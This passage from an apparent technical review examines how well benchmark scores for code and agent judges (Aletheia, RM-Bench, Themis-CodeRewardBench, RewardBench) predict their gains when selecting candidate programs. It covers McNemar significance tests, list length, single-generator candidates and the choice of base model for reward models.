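Seven judges form only 21 pairs, so small changes in their order produce large changes in the correlation. For the 7B judges, a correlation of 0.90 means that list accuracy put 20 of the 21 pairs in the right order, and 0.71 means that RM-Bench got 18 right. The correlation for Themis-CodeRewardBench's correctness score rises from slightly below zero for the smallest judges to almost 1 for the largest, probably partly by chance.

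Many of the selection results were also too close to rank reliably. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where one judge's pick was correct and the other's was not. If one judge is right on 25 of these problems and the other on 15, the first has solved about one percentage point more of the 1,055 problems, but the difference is not statistically significant. They found 37 pairs of judges with a significant difference at the 5% level and checked whether each benchmark ranked the better judge higher.

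τ predicted all 37, although it also rewards a judge for ordering programs that are all wrong. Its lead over list accuracy is only two pairs, too few to show that it predicts better. Part of the reason may be that the smallest judges often failed to give a readable verdict. One of them did so only 43% of the time. List accuracy counts an unreadable verdict as wrong, while τ leaves it out.

Aletheia also had an advantage over the other benchmarks because all 21 judges had been trained on its training data. Aletheia's test lists and LiveCodeBench both contain competition programs, while Themis-CodeRewardBench includes many other kinds of code. The results show that Aletheia can be used to compare training methods for judges of competition programs, but it is unknown whether it would rank judges from different developers equally well.

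Venkatkrishna and colleagues checked four of their conclusions about training against the selection results and the two outside benchmarks:

- Long reasoning matters more for larger judges.
- Learning from fresh attempts by the judge itself matters less for larger judges.
- Raising the reasoning limit above 8,000 tokens helps larger judges more.
- For the two larger sizes, a cheaper compromise that refreshes the judge's attempts less often is no better than training on a fixed set of them.

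The selection results and RM-Bench supported all four patterns, and Themis-CodeRewardBench supported all but the third. Agreement on these broad patterns is more convincing than the exact correlations because it doesn't depend on which of two nearly equal judges ranks higher.

### Features that should help prediction

Aletheia uses lists of candidates instead of pairs, draws the candidates from a single generator, and includes wrong answers that are almost right. Its makers expected each of these features to help its scores predict selection gains. There are good arguments for all three, but less evidence than one might expect.

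Using a single generator removes differences in style. It also avoids a bias, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from the model they were trained from. But when Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's mixed responses with responses from the generator used for selection, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Malik and colleagues compared single-model and mixed lists of factual answers and found no clear difference in difficulty. Judges' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Most of RewardBench 2 uses mixed lists.

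These results are mainly for ordinary text and may not hold for programs, since the ranking of some judges on CodeJudgeBench changed with the model that generated the code. A benchmark built from one model's code therefore wouldn't show how well a judge does on another's.

The direct evidence for longer lists comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared two and five responses per prompt. Using five improved prediction slightly. In a fairer test that fixed the total number of responses, adding responses per prompt still generally improved prediction more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With a list, a judge can also fail by overrating a single program, as in real selection.

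The evidence is weakest for including almost-correct programs in a benchmark. Aletheia's hard lists change the comparison between judges. A 14B judge trained on a fixed set of attempts was 6.7 points behind the full method on average but 0.7 points ahead on the hard lists. However, the correlations with selection use the average over all four test sets, so they can't show whether the hard lists contributed. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted selection best, ahead of pairs near the top. But their responses had a continuous quality score, and choosing the second-best of several good answers loses little quality. When a program must pass every test, choosing an almost-correct one is as bad as choosing a hopeless one.

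Matching the benchmark to the task has better support than any of the three. The evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' results by task and from the two reward models trained on Skywork data. The mathematics part of RewardBench 2 is a partial exception, since it also predicted selection on HumanEval+.

### Combining several benchmarks

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, studied a similar prediction problem at an earlier step. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters and tested which of the chat models' scores on 33 ordinary benchmarks predicted the reward models' RewardBench scores. Several of the benchmarks had correlations of at least 0.8 with RewardBench.

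But these benchmarks were a poor way to pick the best base models. Ahrabian and colleagues measured the overlap between the top k base models on a benchmark and the k that made the best reward models. If three of a benchmark's top five are also among the five that made the best reward models, the overlap is 60%. For small k, the overlap was low even for benchmarks with high correlations, because a correlation over 40 models depends mostly on separating good models from bad ones.

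The researchers then fitted a formula that combines a model's parameter count with its scores on two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. For the top five to ten models, the formula's picks overlapped with the actual top models 18% more on average than the picks of the single benchmark with the highest correlation. The final formula was fitted to all 40 models and the overlap was measured on the same models, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new ones. The formula also predicted another benchmark score, not a gain in selection. The study supports looking at several relevant benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that a combined score finds the best selector.

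### Judges of agent runs

All these correlations come from judges of single responses. The comparisons of agent judges described earlier involve far fewer judges and give conflicting results. For Men and colleagues' five judges, benchmark scores closely matched success in a guided search, but the SWE-Gym judge and SWE-RM had almost equal AUCs and very different selection results.

Ranking agent judges by their gains also requires many tasks. Suppose two judges choose among runs for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and on 60 issues exactly one of them picks a successful run. By McNemar's test, the better judge would need to lead by about 16 issues, or 3.2 percentage points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with Nemotron, adaptive rubrics beat SWE-RM by nine issues. If gains differed by so little, even a study of dozens of agent judges might be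 unable to rank most of them.
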